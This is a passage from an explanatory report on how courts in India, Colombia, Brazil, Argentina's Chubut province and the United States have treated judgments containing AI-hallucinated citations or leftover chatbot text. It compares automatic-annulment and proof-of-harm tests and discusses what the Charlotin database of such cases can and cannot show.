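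She criticised the reasoning because the judge seemed to have weighed the evidence before ruling on whether it was valid, but she did not identify a false statement of fact or law in point IV. The leftover sentence proves that nobody read that page carefully before the judge signed it, but not that the rest of the page was wrong. She also acknowledged that without the sentence the court would never have discovered the use of AI.

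The prosecutors complained to the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, which undid the annulment in March 2026. In *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*, the court held that a judgment may be annulled only if an irregularity substantially affects a constitutional guarantee or causes a party concrete harm. It agreed that Chubut's rules on generative AI, which require effective human control, bind every judge, but breaking them doesn't automatically invalidate a judgment.

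The judges also held that appeal courts review the reasons a judge gives in writing, not how he arrived at them. A judge's deliberation is secret, so he doesn't have to list the materials he consulted. The judges sent the case back to a new panel to rule on Payalef's original complaints about the evidence, which the first panel had not decided.

That solution protects Payalef if the written reasons are bad. If the footage was inadmissible, the new panel can say so, even if AI wrote the paragraph that admitted it. The solution protects him much less if the reasons are plausible but the judge never weighed the arguments himself, because Payalef would have to show harm from a process that the ruling allows the judge to keep secret.

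### Automatic annulment or proof of harm

India's rule and Chubut's deal with different defects. India's applies to invented precedents and annuls a decision without proof of harm, whereas Chubut requires that proof. Point IV of Payalef's judgment was "without citations", so India's rule would probably not have applied to it. An AI-written paragraph that cites nothing may therefore be safe from annulment in both places.

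The rules conflict when a judgment contains an invented precedent. The Indian Supreme Court would set the judgment aside at once. A court using Chubut's test would first ask whether the invented precedent had harmed anybody, and in Singh's case that court might have upheld the decision because of the clause in the guarantee.

| Ruling | Who raised the AI or citation problem | Evidence of AI use | Test | Result |
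|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, Singh | Losing party, in her second appeal | Inferred from invented authorities | Does the decision rely on any invented precedent? | Set aside |
| Colombia, Chadid | The Supreme Court itself | None stated | Were the false quotations the decision's only basis? | Set aside |
| Andhra Pradesh, land dispute | Losing party | The judge admitted it | Did the judge state and apply the law correctly? | Upheld, then reviewed by the Supreme Court |
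| Brazil, two bank cases | The appeals panel itself | Red notice on the judgments | Did the judge take full responsibility and show human reasoning? | Set aside |
| Chubut, first appeal | The appeals court itself | Leftover chatbot sentence | Can the court trace the judge's reasoning and confirm human control? | Annulled |
| Chubut, highest court | Prosecutors, who contested the annulment | Leftover chatbot sentence | Was there a substantial breach of a guarantee or concrete harm? | Annulment undone |

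The choice of test can change a court's reversal rate even if its AI tool makes the same errors. Suppose that losing parties challenge 100 decisions, each with an invented precedent. In 50 of them, the invented precedent is the only basis for the decision, and it states the law wrongly in 20 of those and correctly in the other 30. In the remaining 50, it states the law correctly and the judge also gave good independent reasons. A court would overturn all 100 under the Indian Supreme Court's rule, 50 under the Colombian judges' reasoning and 20 under the Andhra Pradesh High Court's test.

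The case for automatic annulment is that the higher court doesn't have to guess what the judge would have decided without the invented material, and that a judge can't escape the consequences because real law happens to support the ruling. A US federal judge in Alabama made the second argument about lawyers in July 2025, according to a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin. The lawyers had filed invented citations and asked her to consider that real cases supported the same point. She called that "a stroke of pure luck" and refused to reduce the sanctions for it. But she was punishing the people who had made the mistake, whereas annulling a judgment also penalises parties who did nothing wrong.

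In Singh's case, the bank's application goes back to the tribunal where it started, although the bank's lawyers had not supplied the invented cases. In a court with a large backlog, a party in that position might wait years for a new decision. The Supreme Court asked for a ruling within two weeks, but that can't become the norm if there are many such cases. A test based on harm avoids much of this delay, but the higher court has to work out the correct law itself, as the Andhra Pradesh High Court did, and give the parties the reasons that the trial judge should have given them.

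Automatic annulment also gives losing parties a strong reason to check every citation, since one invented case is now enough to win a new hearing. Reversals in India could therefore rise even if judges make fewer mistakes.

### Errors that judges corrected without an appeal

Some errors never reach a higher court. In 2023, a Brazilian federal judge was found to have signed a ruling that cited precedents ChatGPT had invented and attributed to the Superior Court of Justice. The losing party's lawyer could not find them and complained to the judiciary's disciplinary authorities, and the National Council of Justice (CNJ) opened an investigation. The judge called it a mistake and pointed to his workload. Disciplinary complaints don't appear in appeal statistics, so a count of successful appeals would miss this error.

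In the United States, two federal judges withdrew rulings in July 2025. The first did so in a New Jersey case involving the company CorMedix. The defendant wrote to the judge pointing out errors in his opinion. Charlotin's database lists them as one invented case, five false quotations and two misrepresented cases. The judge withdrew the opinion without giving a reason and later issued a new one that didn't mention the old one.

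In Mississippi, a judge replaced an order in a case brought by a teachers' union, the Jackson Federation of Teachers. According to Charlotin, the original order contained a false quotation from a legal rule and misrepresented material from the case in five places. When the lawyers asked for an explanation, the judge said that the order contained "clerical errors" and that he did not need to explain further.

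Both judges gave a fuller account only after a congressional investigation began. The New Jersey judge blamed an intern who had used ChatGPT, and the Mississippi judge blamed a law clerk who had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Without the investigation, the official record would show that two decisions were replaced as a routine matter, with no sign of an AI error.

### How many cases are known

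Charlotin's database is the largest public collection of these cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) counted 712 decisions in it in December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. The database held 1,502 in late May 2026. By 12 October it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data.

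Nearly all the entries concern mistakes by people filing documents, not by judges. Vaquill counted 885 American entries for people representing themselves and 587 that involved a lawyer. About 20 named neither, including entries about experts and prosecutors as well as judges. So judges account for at most about 20 American entries, or 1.3%, not counting any that name both a judge and a lawyer.

The worldwide share may be higher. Charlotin names a judge as the AI user in three of 44 consecutive entries from 4 to 24 July 2025 (about 7%). Two are the New Jersey and Mississippi rulings. The third is from Italy, where the highest court quashed a decision that misrepresented two precedents, and Charlotin infers that AI was used. That month was probably unusual, since 7% of the whole database would be about 150 cases, while the American figures suggest a worldwide total in the dozens.

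A few dozen is tiny compared with the output of the world's courts. Either judges almost never let an AI error into a decision, or most errors never reach a database like this one. There are several reasons to think the database undercounts them.

Charlotin's database normally includes a case only if a court does more than mention the AI use in passing and finds or implies that somebody relied on hallucinated content. Charlotin writes that he does not track the wider set of fake citations. If a judge quietly replaces a faulty judgment and nobody investigates, there may be no document to list.

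Someone also has to notice the error. When a lawyer cites an invented case, the opponent has a reason to look it up, and the judge's staff may do so too. But only the losing party has a strong reason to check the cases cited in a judgment, and in small-claims court that party often has no lawyer. Singh had a lawyer and a large sum at stake, and the invented authorities in her case still got through an appeal.

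The database also records only hallucinated content, mostly fake cases and false quotations. These are the easiest AI errors to prove, because anyone with access to the law reports can check whether a case exists. The deciding issue in the rulings from India, Brazil, Colombia and Chubut was never a faulty transcript, a wrong label or an argument left out of a summary, although sorting and transcription are among the most common uses of AI in courts with large backlogs.

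Coverage is also uneven by country. The United States accounts for 68% of the entries. Citizen Digital's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs* reported in June 2026 that the database had examples from 35 countries. Most of the world's court systems are missing, most likely because nobody has reported cases from them.

Some entries could be false positives, since Charlotin includes a few decisions where a party alleged AI use but the court did not confirm it. An entry also doesn't mean the outcome was wrong. In the article that Citizen Digital carried, Charlotin told the news agency AFP that lawyers who file hallucinated material sometimes win anyway because they were right on the merits. The total is therefore a minimum count of hallucinations in court documents, not of wrong decisions.

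The database's growth is equally hard to interpret. It tripled in less than ten months, but in that time more people used AI, more opponents learned to check citations and more judges wrote about the problem. Nobody knows how many judgments or filings contained AI text, so the database can't be used to calculate an error rate. If it listed twice as many judges next year, judges might have made twice as many mistakes, or losing parties might have started looking up the cases cited in the judgments against them.
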